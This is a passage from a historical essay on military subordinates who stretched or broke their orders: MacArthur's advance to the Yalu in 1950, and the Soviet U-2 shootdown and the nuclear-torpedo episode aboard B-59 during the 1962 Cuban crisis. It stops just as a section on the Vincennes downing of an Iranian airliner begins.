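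The rest of the message may have done as much harm as the famous phrase. In it, Marshall told MacArthur that the US government would find it convenient if he acted first and cited military necessity afterwards. Less than four weeks later, MacArthur justified an action to Marshall in the same way, after the fact.

### The orders of October

On 17 October MacArthur drew a new line for his non-Korean troops, about 30 miles north of the old one and within roughly 40 miles of the Chinese border in places. He had changed a plan approved by the president without asking, though he could perhaps claim that he was still keeping to the letter of the directive, because only South Koreans would go beyond the new line. General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff and one of the Joint Chiefs, later called this "the first, but not the last, stretching" of MacArthur's orders. The Chiefs did not object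 at the time, or two days later, when he told his commanders to prepare for a rapid advance to the border.

On 24 October he removed the restriction altogether. He authorised his commanders to use "any and all ground forces" to secure all of North Korea and urged them to advance as fast as possible. He asked only that South Koreans replace other troops near the border where feasible.

This time the Chiefs reacted, though mildly. They reminded MacArthur of the directive, assured him that he "undoubtedly had sound reasons", and asked what the reasons were, since his action was "a matter of some concern here". His reply, described in Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*, reached them the next day.

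MacArthur called his order a matter of military necessity, because the South Korean army had neither the strength nor the leaders to take and hold the border region alone. He may have been right about that army, and Chinese troops soon routed several of its regiments. But its weakness was a reason to ask for new instructions, and he could have had an answer within a day.

His other arguments were about wording. He pointed out that the Chiefs had made the restriction only "a matter of policy" and had said that the directive might need modification. He did not address who had the authority to modify it. He also argued that Marshall's message had already loosened the restriction. If he believed this, it is odd that he was still holding non-Korean troops behind a line on 17 October, almost three weeks after the message arrived. He had told his commanders that the line was based on an expectation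 of surrender, which may explain this, but the appeal to Marshall looks rather like an afterthought.

Finally, MacArthur claimed that he had covered the entire subject at Wake Island, the Pacific island where he had met Truman on 15 October. Korean War Online reports that nobody else who attended recorded any mention of it. In fact, according to the notes of the main meeting, he promised to form a buffer of South Korean troops in the north and pull all other troops back to a line just above Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. He and Truman had also talked alone for about an hour, so one can't entirely rule out that he raised it then.

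The Chiefs let the order stand.

This case is closer to stretched guidance than to open defiance, because MacArthur never refused an instruction. He claimed that his instructions already allowed what he was doing, which left his superiors to accept the claim or confront him over it. Even so, James has "no question" that MacArthur disobeyed, and Collins told the Senate in 1951 that the order of 24 October violated a directive, as it clearly did in spirit.

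### Near the border by air

The Chiefs' orders for the air war were also vague enough that senior officials in Washington disagreed about what they meant. In June the Chiefs had told MacArthur to keep his aircraft "well clear" of the Chinese and Soviet frontiers. On 12 August, seven weeks into the war, his bombers hit an oil depot at Rashin, a port within 17 miles of the Soviet border. The State Department protested that this broke the order. General Omar Bradley, the Chiefs' chairman, thought 17 miles was ample, and Truman sided with him.

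On 8 October, two American jets strafed an airfield some 60 miles inside the Soviet Union. History Collection's *America Accidentally Attacked the Soviet Union and Other Lesser Known History Moments* identifies it as Sukhaya Rechka, near Vladivostok. More exact instructions would not have prevented the attack, because the two pilots, Quanbeck and Diefendorf, thought they were attacking a North Korean airfield. They had crossed the coast well north of the Soviet border, believing they were well south of it.

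The Soviet government protested the next day. On 10 October the Joint Chiefs, without waiting to learn whether the charge was true, told MacArthur to make sure his units obeyed the border orders. An investigation confirmed the charge, and the American ambassador to the United Nations apologised before the Security Council and offered to pay for the damage. *The Conflict Almost Won* calls the attack potentially the most dangerous of the border incidents. American fighters had also strafed an airstrip in Manchuria by mistake in August.

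The pilots understood their order and thought they were obeying it, so they were not stretching their instructions. To prevent this kind of error, the State Department proposed a fixed latitude that American aircraft would not cross. The Chiefs rejected the proposal on 1 November because UN troops were by then advancing towards the border and would need air support there. MacArthur's ground order, which the Chiefs had questioned a week before, had thus become one of the reasons for not restraining his pilots.

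Four days later MacArthur ordered his air commander, General George Stratemeyer, to destroy the Korean ends of all the bridges over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and Manchuria. Stratemeyer was also to destroy every factory, city and village south of the river, with a few exceptions such as the hydroelectric plants. MacArthur did not ask for permission. His staff mentioned the bridges to Washington in a routine teleconference, and the raid might have gone ahead unnoticed if Stratemeyer had not separately told the air force about his orders.

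According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, Stratemeyer's message arrived about three and a half hours before take-off. The deputy secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, hurried to the State Department. Officials there had promised to consult the British government before doing anything that might affect Manchuria, and they were seeking the Security Council's support that day. They reached Truman in Missouri, where he had gone to vote. About eighty minutes before take-off, the Chiefs ordered MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border.

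He obeyed, "under the gravest protest that I can make". He wrote that men and equipment were pouring over the bridges and threatened "the ultimate destruction of the forces under my command". He warned that every hour of delay would mean more American casualties, and he wanted the president told personally. Only two days earlier, he had advised the Chiefs against hasty conclusions about the Chinese.

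Truman gave way. In a cable the State Department has published as *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief, Far East* (1950), the Chiefs told MacArthur that the situation was "considerably changed" from his previous report. They allowed him to bomb the Korean end of the bridges if he still thought it essential to the safety of his forces, and told him to take "extreme care" to avoid violating Manchurian territory and airspace. The bombers cut four of the twelve bridges in about four weeks, but large numbers of Chinese soldiers had crossed before the raids began, and by the end of the four weeks the river was freezing over.

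### Why his superiors let him go on

Japan's prime minister had no authority over the Kwantung Army in 1931, but Truman could dismiss MacArthur or, as the bridges affair showed, stop him with a cable. In October 1950 nobody in Washington wanted to use either power to enforce the border restriction.

The victory at Inchon was one reason MacArthur's superiors were reluctant to challenge him. On the day Marshall sent his message, Truman congratulated MacArthur on a victory that "few operations in military history can match" (Truman Library, 1950). Newspapers were reporting that the Joint Chiefs had opposed the landing, and the Chiefs felt obliged to deny it. Collins had doubts about how MacArthur meant to organise his command in North Korea, but did not press them. He later recalled that he and his colleagues had been "perhaps somewhat overawed". Marshall, who might have stood up to MacArthur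 more easily, had been in office for barely a month when the October orders arrived.

American practice also favoured the commander on the spot, though MacArthur was about 700 miles from the front. Truman approved the bridge raids largely because MacArthur was closer to events and felt so strongly about the raids. Washington had noticed that MacArthur's reports of 4 and 6 November conflicted, but it had no quick way to find out which was accurate. On 9 November, the day after the raids began, Bradley told the National Security Council that he doubted bombing bridges would stop the Chinese. This is a familiar form of the principal-agent problem, in which the agent supplies most of the facts the principal must use to judge him.

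American officials had also kept the wording vague, partly on purpose, because they wanted to enter North Korea without making an issue of the 38th parallel. The UN General Assembly's resolution of 7 October called for "all appropriate steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea and for elections to unify it, but left open whether soldiers were to do the unifying. The Chiefs sent MacArthur the text as general guidance and told him that it was not a directive. He concluded that his mission was to clear and unify the whole country. To overrule him clearly, Washington would have had to specify where American troops must stop and what would happen beyond that point, which it had avoided doing for weeks.

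Each time Washington failed to object, it also became harder to object later. By 9 November, Washington had adopted MacArthur's reading of his orders. At a meeting that day, Bradley explained that MacArthur's forces were dispersed because he had been directed to occupy the entire country. The Chiefs had directed him in September only to destroy the North Korean army, but nobody at the meeting questioned Bradley's account.

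MacArthur's superiors might have resisted more if they had expected China to intervene in force. The CIA advised on 12 October that a full-scale Chinese intervention was not probable in 1950. MacArthur told Truman much the same at Wake Island, and James is right that he misled nobody, because the president's advisers already believed it. If China was going to stay out, it hardly seemed worth humiliating a victorious general over which troops reached the Yalu.

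### What brought China into the war

The dates do not support the common account of the war, given by the Marshall Foundation (2017), that MacArthur exceeded his UN mandate, took American troops to within miles of China and, "perhaps inevitably", drew the Chinese in.

Chinese troops were already in Korea when MacArthur lifted the restriction on 24 October. The main force began crossing the Yalu on 19 October, though Korean War Online dates the first crossings from 14 October, and one prisoner claimed to have crossed on the 12th. Mao Zedong had decided to intervene earlier in the month. About 180,000 men, on paper, entered Korea in October, and an army of that size needs time to prepare after its government decides to send it. MacArthur's order of 17 October therefore also came too late to explain the crossing. An American consul reported that Beijing formally decided to intervene on 24 October,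 but if it did make a decision that day, it was ratifying an intervention already under way.

China had also said beforehand that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, though not if the South Koreans did so alone. The premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador this in the first days of October, and the warning reached Washington on 3 October. Truman suspected a bluff, partly because he thought the ambassador too friendly to the Chinese. American patrols crossed on 7 October and a full invasion followed on the 9th, with the approval of the president and the support of the General Assembly, which voted 47 to 5. The Chinese foreign ministry's public warning, a few days before the first crossings, was about the parallel too.

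China entered the war because of an advance that Washington had authorised. It is also doubtful that Washington kept to its own September directive, which let MacArthur go north only if China made no threat to oppose him there. Zhou's message is hard to read as anything but such a threat. The president and his advisers were entitled to decide that it was not serious, but in doing so they loosened the directive's conditions before MacArthur did.

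MacArthur's disregard of the restriction probably had more effect on how badly the following weeks went. The first Chinese attacks, from 25 October, fell mainly on South Korean units, which the directive had always allowed near the border. On the night of 1 November the Chinese also trapped the American 8th Cavalry Regiment at Unsan, north of the line MacArthur had originally set for American troops. They then broke contact and withdrew into the hills for almost three weeks.

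That pause was the best chance to pull back to the waist of the peninsula. The Joint Chiefs suggested to MacArthur that his mission needed reconsidering, and on 9 November they advised Marshall that holding a line short of the border was feasible. MacArthur rejected any halt. He compared a British idea for a buffer zone to the surrender of Czech territory to Hitler in 1938, and on 17 November he assured the American ambassador that no more than 30,000 Chinese soldiers could have slipped into North Korea. The National Security Council left his orders unchanged. According to Korean War Online, strong Chinese forces struck the centre and right of Walker's army on the evening of 25 November, and the South Korean corps on his flank scattered. The whole army was soon in headlong retreat.

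It is hard to know whether a halt would have prevented this. Dutch diplomats passed on a report that China would go no further if the UN forces stopped fifty miles from the Yalu, but Swedish and Burmese reports indicated that China was already preparing a larger intervention. *The Conflict Almost Won* attributes the intervention to fear of an American presence near China and of a non-communist Korea allied with the United States and Japan. A buffer would have eased only part of that fear. But a shorter line would have been easier to defend, so MacArthur's advance very likely made the defeat worse. By then, however, he had the consent of his government, which had met to discuss the danger and left the matter to his discretion.

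### Dismissal

Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April 1951, mainly for his public statements. In December 1950 the Joint Chiefs had passed on a presidential order, quoted in Papers Past's *Memoranda Released* (1951), that no speech or press release on foreign policy be issued without clearance from the State Department. In March they told him that Washington was preparing an announcement about a settlement in Korea. Before it was made, MacArthur issued his own statement threatening China with a wider war. In a cable of 24 March, transcribed in WW2DB's *US Joint Chiefs of Staff Message to MacArthur to Limit Statements* (1951), the Chiefs reminded him of the December order.

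Public defiance was much easier to punish than a generous reading of a directive. Anyone could compare MacArthur's public statement with the order to clear such statements first, but he could defend his order of 24 October by quoting George Marshall, the secretary of defense. According to Time's *The Secretary's Rebuttal*, Marshall told the Senate hearings on the dismissal that commanders had often disliked their orders, but that it was unprecedented for a theatre commander to publicly oppose his government's foreign and military policy.

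Collins told the same hearings that the October order had mattered too. He said MacArthur had violated a policy without consulting the Chiefs, who had gradually come to fear that he would do it again over something "of a more serious nature".

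## Cuba, October 1962: a shot against standing orders and a submarine out of contact

On 27 October 1962, two Soviet generals in Cuba decided to shoot down an American aircraft. Their commander had forbidden his troops to fire on American planes without his direct order, but he was ill and had gone to rest. The generals made the decision within minutes, whereas MacArthur had put his orders in writing and his superiors had had time to object. The same day in the Atlantic, a Soviet submarine captain who could not reach Moscow apparently concluded that war might have begun, and ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo.

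The Soviet Union had secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba, and on 14 October an American U-2, a high-flying reconnaissance plane, photographed them. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and, from 24 October, imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had put General Issa Pliev, a former cavalryman he trusted, in command of the Soviet troops on the island. In *Dragon Lady Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy uses the testimony of Pliev's officers to reconstruct what they did.

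### What Pliev's troops were allowed to fire at

Pliev took his orders from Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister. In *Telegram TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, sent on 22 October, Malinovsky (1962) told him to raise his troops' readiness and join the Cuban army in repelling any American landing, without using nuclear weapons. (Trostnik and Pavlov were the two men's code names.) The telegram did not mention aircraft that came only to take photographs.

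From 23 October US Navy jets flew low over the missile sites. General Leonid Garbuz, Pliev's deputy for combat readiness, remembered dozens of them overhead every hour and mistook the noise for psychological warfare. American commanders did hope that Soviet crews would get used to the flights and fail to tell bombers from reconnaissance planes when a real strike came. They were therefore content to make it harder for Soviet officers to judge whether an attack had begun, and Soviet orders to fire depended on that judgment.

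On the evening of 26 October Pliev cabled Moscow that he would use all available anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck his sites. The order took effect at once, and Khrushchev and Malinovsky approved it afterwards. The crews stayed up all night waiting for an attack.

No strike had come by about 8 a.m. on 27 October, and rain was making one less likely, so Pliev lowered the alert. Major Nikolai Serovoi, the duty officer at an air defence headquarters in Camagüey, in central Cuba, recalled that the new order was to keep smaller crews on duty and to fire only if the enemy attacked directly. Pliev's deputies also knew that nobody was to fire on an American plane without his personal order.

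Half an hour later, at 4.30 p.m. in Moscow, Malinovsky sent Pliev another telegram. He "categorically" confirmed that Pliev could not use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow, and told him to confirm receipt. He did not mention anti-aircraft missiles.

Each of these orders left some room for the shot that followed. The order of 26 October relied on somebody recognising a strike, and it encouraged everyone to expect one. The morning order narrowed the condition for firing, but it went to exhausted men who had spent the night preparing to fire and who still had their missiles. Serovoi was starting a second consecutive 24-hour shift. Pliev's personal veto leaned towards "never" in the always/never dilemma, but nothing physical enforced it, and he does not seem to have said who should decide if nobody could find him.

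### The decision to fire

Soviet radar picked up Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 at 9.12 a.m., flying at more than 20 kilometres. Anderson photographed Soviet positions as he flew over the headquarters at Camagüey, south to Manzanillo, east past the American naval base at Guantanamo, and then towards the north coast. Regimental commanders kept demanding that Serovoi let them shoot.

Serovoi called Pliev's bunker near Havana. Pliev, who had kidney disease and had not slept, was away resting, and his deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, was on duty. When Garbuz arrived at about 10 a.m., Grechko told him that a "guest" had been circling for more than an hour and that Washington would have the pictures within hours. The radar operator said the plane would be back at Guantanamo in five minutes. As Garbuz remembered it, Grechko then said he had decided to shoot it down and added, "I guess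 we'll both answer for it." Garbuz agreed.

The U-2 disappeared from radar before anyone could fire. The generals did not withdraw the order, and when the plane reappeared a few minutes later, a battery near Banes in eastern Cuba launched S-75 missiles at it. Two exploded close enough to bring it down. Anderson was killed at about 10.20 a.m.

It is unclear why nobody woke Pliev. Anderson had been in Cuban airspace for more than an hour, and Grechko had time to discuss the matter with Garbuz. The generals may have tried to wake him and failed, or they may not have wanted to hear his answer.

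They certainly knew they were breaking an order, but they may well have believed they were doing what Pliev would have wanted. The evening before, Garbuz and Pliev had discussed which sites the Americans had found and what they would have to move. A plane photographing the rest seemed to threaten the whole force. But shooting down one plane could not keep the deployment secret. Garbuz and Pliev had already reported to Moscow that the Americans had uncovered some of the strategic sites, and Malinovsky counted eight American violations of Cuban airspace that day.

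Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, later said that Grechko acted at the urging of the Cubans. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had been insisting that an invasion was coming, which probably added to the tension. But in Garbuz's and Serovoi's accounts, the pressure on Grechko that morning came from Soviet regimental commanders, and he gave the photographs as his reason.

Khrushchev was exchanging letters with Kennedy about a settlement, but Malinovsky had not mentioned this in either of his two telegrams to Pliev. The government therefore had important information that its officers lacked, in addition to the usual principal-agent problem of officers knowing things their government does not. An officer who expected bombs within hours had a much stronger reason to destroy the plane than one who knew a deal was close.

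### How Washington read the shot

McNamara gave Kennedy the news during a meeting of the president's crisis committee. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that a surface-to-air missile had hit the plane, which meant that Soviet troops, not Cubans, had fired. "This is much of an escalation by them, isn't it?" Kennedy asked. McNamara said it was. Kennedy then asked how the shot fit with the conciliatory letter Khrushchev had sent the night before, and McNamara did not know.

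In the exchange that Plokhy quotes, nobody suggested that the two messages conflicted because Khrushchev had sent only one of them. Taylor's colleagues treated his evidence of which army had fired as evidence of what Moscow wanted.

That reading was dangerous because an attack was already under discussion. In Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), McNamara says that Taylor reported at about 4 p.m. that the Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike on Monday, 29 October, and an invasion a week later, and that most of the civilian advisers agreed. The State Department's list of documents from 27 October includes a paper on how the Soviet Union would probably respond if the United States retaliated against an anti-aircraft site.

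That night the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports that Kennedy said the military was demanding that the president arm the reconnaissance planes and answer fire with fire, and that the government would have to do it. Grechko's shot had thus made it more likely that another shot would start a battle.

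McNamara learned only in 1992 that 162 nuclear warheads had been in Cuba. He believed that Soviet troops would "almost surely" have used some of them against an invasion. That seems too confident, because Malinovsky had forbidden their use that morning. But the same troops had been told not to shoot at reconnaissance planes, and they shot one down anyway.

Washington also had trouble with its own forces. On the same day, another U-2, flown by Captain Charles Maultsby on an air-sampling mission, lost its way over the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, the part of Siberia nearest Alaska. American fighters carrying nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. McNamara's colleagues feared that the Soviets would mistake the flight for a last look at targets before an attack, and McNamara called that mistake plausible. Maultsby had strayed by accident and had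 not disobeyed orders, but Soviet officers watching on radar could not have known that.

### Did the shot push Khrushchev to settle?

Malinovsky reported the shot to Khrushchev in a memorandum timed at 10.45 a.m. on 28 October, more than sixteen hours after it happened (*Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, 1962). He gave the plane's route, said it had spent 81 minutes over Cuba, and explained that the 507th Anti-Aircraft Missile Regiment had shot it down to keep the photographs from the Americans. He did not mention that the shot broke an order or say who had given the command to fire.

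Khrushchev then met the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, which approved dismantling the missiles. By 4 p.m. Malinovsky was cabling Pliev to begin. In the same telegram he told Pliev that "you were too hasty in shooting down" the plane, because an agreement had been emerging. He mildly rebuked Pliev for the timing, not for disobedience, although Pliev was the one senior officer who had not taken part in the decision to shoot.

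Plokhy argues that the shot was a turning point because it showed Khrushchev that he was losing control of his troops, and that fear of what they might do next became a key factor in his decision to accept Kennedy's terms. The best evidence comes from Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troianovsky, who recalled that Khrushchev was "seriously alarmed" to learn that a middle-ranking commander had ordered the launch, and that everyone felt a single spark might cause an explosion. The timing also fits, since the order to dismantle came only about five hours after Malinovsky's memorandum. At 6.30 p.m. Moscow time Malinovsky sent a further telegram, which referred to an order not to use S-75s and told Pliev to keep his fighters on the ground as well, to avoid collisions with American reconnaissance planes. Moscow evidently wanted to give local commanders fewer chances to start a clash.

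There are several reasons to doubt this. Khrushchev had been moving towards a settlement before the shot. In his letter of 26 October he offered to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he also asked Kennedy to remove American missiles from Turkey. In his own telegram, Malinovsky described an agreement as already emerging before the shot. Plokhy himself says that Khrushchev softened after American bomber forces went to their highest alert short of war on 24 October. On the night of the 27th, Kennedy secretly offered to take the missiles out of Turkey, so Khrushchev could have most of what he had asked for.

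Three developments may help explain why Khrushchev stopped bargaining on the morning of 28 October. Kennedy had made a better offer, Kennedy's brother had warned of retaliation, and Khrushchev had learned of an unauthorised launch. Troianovsky's recollection shows that the launch frightened Khrushchev, but not that he would have held out without it. It probably made him settle sooner. It may also have contributed to the settlement through its effect on Kennedy, since Plokhy thinks the loss of the plane made him try harder for a deal.

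The shot had the opposite effect from Ishiwara's action in Manchuria. Ishiwara had given his government a province that it would have lost by disowning him. Grechko's action left Khrushchev with only a dead pilot and some wreckage, so he had good reason to prevent a repetition. In a letter that day, Khrushchev nevertheless tried to reassure Kennedy by pointing out that Soviet officers controlled the missiles.

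### The hunt for B-59

On 1 October four diesel submarines had left northern Russia for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo among its weapons. Each nuclear warhead yielded 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded one of the submarines, B-59, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board.

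The US Navy wanted a way to make submarines surface and identify themselves without attacking them. On 24 October, Rusk instructed the American embassy in *Telegram 987 to Moscow* (1962) to pass the method to the Soviet government. American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a sonar code meaning "rise to surface", and the submarine should then surface on an easterly course. Kennedy disliked the plan. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that his brother described the discussion of these charges as the time of the president's greatest worry.

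Accounts disagree on whether the message reached the submarines. The Soviet commanders said in interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. But Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that Moscow broadcast it to the boats on 25 October and that Savitsky had it. His source is Peter Huchthausen, an American veteran of the hunt whose book contains a good deal of imagined dialogue. The National Security Archive's chronology gives the same date, but it also relies on Huchthausen, so it doesn't independently confirm Drent's account.

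The commanders are probably the better witnesses, though they had some interest in saying that nobody had warned them, and Savitsky was dead by the time historians could ask him. When B-59 finally surfaced, it headed east, as the American procedure required. This is only weak evidence that Savitsky had been warned, because east was also away from Cuba and the blockade.

Even a crew that knew the procedure might not have recognised the signal. According to the chronology, which uses American ships' logs, the destroyer Beale dropped practice depth charges at 4.59 p.m. on 27 October, and the destroyer Cony dropped five hand grenades half an hour later. John Peterson, an American officer who took part, recalled that sailors packed grenades into toilet-paper tubes so that the cardboard would hold the pin until the grenades had sunk close to the submarine. He acknowledged in 2002 that the charges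 might have sounded very different to the men in the submarine.

Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept team, compares the experience in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hits it with a sledgehammer. He describes nearly flat batteries, emergency lighting, temperatures of 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and so much carbon dioxide that men on duty fainted one after another. He says this lasted about four hours. According to the logs, B-59 surfaced at about 8.50 p.m., just under four hours after the Beale's first charges, so his memory seems good on this point.

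### The rules for the nuclear torpedo

Accounts also differ on what Savitsky was allowed to do with the torpedo. The commanders had sealed orders that they could open only at sea, according to the fleet's report on the voyage, published by the National Security Archive. Drent cites a Russian journalist, Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen veteran submariners. According to Mozgovoi, a captain could fire the nuclear torpedo only on a special order from the minister of defence.

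Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, remembered a looser rule. The Maritime Executive quotes him as saying that Vice-Admiral Rassokha told the captains at a briefing to use the weapon if the enemy holed the hull below or above the water, or if Moscow gave the order. Rassokha then suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards.

Both versions may be true. Drent finds the looser rule less credible because Huchthausen presents it in invented conversations and later has one of the captains read written orders that match Mozgovoi's strict version. But Ketov was describing what an admiral had told him, and a spoken briefing can easily go further than the written order. An incident on a third boat, B-130, suggests that the strict rule had some effect. Burr and Blanton recount that its captain wanted to impress the political officer and ordered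 his crew to prepare their torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer guarding the weapon warned that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, and reportedly then fainted. The captain told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing it.

### What Savitsky ordered and what Arkhipov did

In Orlov's account, the crisis came while B-59 was still submerged. Savitsky was exhausted and unable to contact the General Staff. After an explosion stronger than the others, he ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, and he promised to sink the Americans even if his own crew died. After consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, he calmed down and decided to surface.

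Burr and Blanton note that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov himself thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch, given the state of the men and the machinery.

Other recollections place the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced. In a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said that American aircraft swept low over the boat with blinding lights and what sounded like gunfire. Savitsky, who was on the conning tower, thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. He could not get down the narrow stairway quickly because the signals officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer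 in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov was on a different submarine, so he must have heard this from others. Two men who were on B-59, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, also recalled that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the weapon. Their memories, which the campaigning magazine Peace News summarises from Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, describe one order under water and another on the surface. But in this version Savitsky did get below, where he ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and aim it at the Cony. They closed the torpedo tube again only after Arkhipov shouted down to stop. That conflicts with the statement that the order never reached the torpedo officer. None of these witnesses saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower. The American Scholar's review of Plokhy's book retells the scene with the caveat "If Plokhy's account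 can be believed".

As far as anyone knows, Arkhipov spoke about the night in public only once. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes the low passes, the searchlights and more than 300 shells from automatic cannon. He says a captain could instinctively have ordered a dive and, once under water, would never have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the boat or past it. In his account of what happened, the lights blinded the captain so badly that he could not give orders, and by the time he could see again it was clear the plane was firing to one side. Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo or anything he had done himself. He was angry with the press for revealing the story, which he saw as an attack on the Soviet navy, so his silence is weak evidence against it.

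The gunfire is doubtful. Drent points out that the American Tracker aircraft had no machine guns and that their crews reported no firing. Later accounts attribute the gunfire to a different type, the Neptune. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the Cony, remembered a Neptune dropping flares to photograph the submarine, and he sent B-59 an apology by flashing light. After hours of explosions, the men on the tower could easily have mistaken magnesium flashes at close range for shooting.

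It is hard to find support for the popular claim that three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire. The popular story also has Arkhipov casting the only vote against. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* tells it this way but warns that the details are controversial. In Mozgovoi's version, firing required an order from the minister. Ketov's three cases include no vote, and Orlov says only that Savitsky consulted the other two officers. Savitsky still could not have fired alone, because the officer who guarded the torpedo slept beside it and was the only one with the keys, according to The Maritime Executive.

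Men from different parts of the submarine recalled Savitsky calling for the nuclear torpedo, so he very likely did at least once, but he was still several steps from firing it. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive said in 2002 that Arkhipov "saved the world". That is true only if nobody else would have stopped Savitsky and Savitsky would not have stopped himself. Arkhipov probably did help to calm him, though, and was there partly by luck. The brigade's staff officers had been spread among the four boats, and he happened to sail on B-59.

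### How lost contact works

Savitsky's problem was that he did not know whether a war had begun. His superiors had not told him to start one, and he did not want to disobey them.

Moscow transmitted to its submarines on a fixed schedule. Drent reports that a captain near Cuba had to come near the surface and raise an antenna at 4 p.m. each day, in full daylight, because this was midnight in Moscow. At least one captain asked for a different hour and did not get it. Sending messages was just as hard. Another boat needed 48 attempts to get one report through. The crews learned about the crisis mainly from American commercial radio. After they returned home, an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive." Arkhipov said they had known the situation was tense, but learned only after their return that it had been close to war.

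The American hunt made the problem worse, because a submarine trying to escape has to stay deep, where it cannot receive the broadcast. The longer the Americans pressed B-59 to surface and identify itself, the less its captain knew about whether the two countries were at peace. He could observe only the ships above him, which were dropping explosives.

The silence did not help Savitsky decide, because he would have heard nothing whether Moscow had no news or American missiles had destroyed it. At Troisvierges in 1914, a unit out of contact carried out an order its government had cancelled, and an officer with a telegram could correct the mistake. Savitsky, by contrast, did not know whether war had begun, and he had to guess from what the Americans were doing.

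Under the written rule, a captain who heard nothing could not fire the torpedo, but Rassokha's version let him fire if he judged that the enemy had holed his boat. In a dark, overheated submarine with failing seals, that judgment might have been wrong. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and malfunctioning equipment might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

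### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to talk. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and two days later he announced over public radio that he would remove the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave both sides time to translate and think.

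The hotline would have helped only a little on 27 October, because it connected Moscow with Washington, not with Pliev's bunker or B-59. Kennedy could have asked whether Khrushchev had ordered the shot, but Khrushchev would first have had to find out, and Kennedy might not have believed the answer.

The hotline has been more useful for explaining military movements before the other side misreads them. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. The link works less well when one side has something to hide. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and later complained publicly that the reply was untrue.

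The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, sets rules for how the two navies' ships and aircraft behave around each other. It bans shining searchlights on a ship's bridge and simulating attacks on the other side's ships, such as by aiming guns or torpedo tubes at them. Aircraft must approach carefully and may not drop objects in a way that endangers ships. Arkhipov's list of what the Americans did to B-59 after it surfaced closely matches the acts these rules cover. The agreement gives submerged submarines much less protection, so it would not have covered the most frightening hours of the hunt. Naval officers from both countries meet every year to review complaints. Writers on autonomous weapons have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

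The agreement seems to have worked fairly well. American officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after 1972, and in October 1973 the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war without exchanging fire. Relations had also improved in other ways by 1972, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the rules. But the annual meetings continued through the hostility of the early 1980s, which suggests that both navies found them useful.

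The agreement did not stop two Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ones in the Black Sea in February 1988. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, and the Soviet government did not accept that they had one. The agreement could restrain captains who took risks on their own initiative, but these captains were carrying out their governments' policies.

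## The Persian Gulf, 1988: a warship that shot down an airliner

On 3 July 1988, five months after the Black Sea collisions, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, thought the airliner was a fighter. He had standing authority to fire at an attacker and had also cleared the shot with his superiors, whereas General Grechko in Cuba had known what he was shooting at and that he was not allowed to shoot.

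Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), sets the crew's testimony beside the ship's data tapes, so we can compare the two almost second by second.

### What Washington had asked its captains to do

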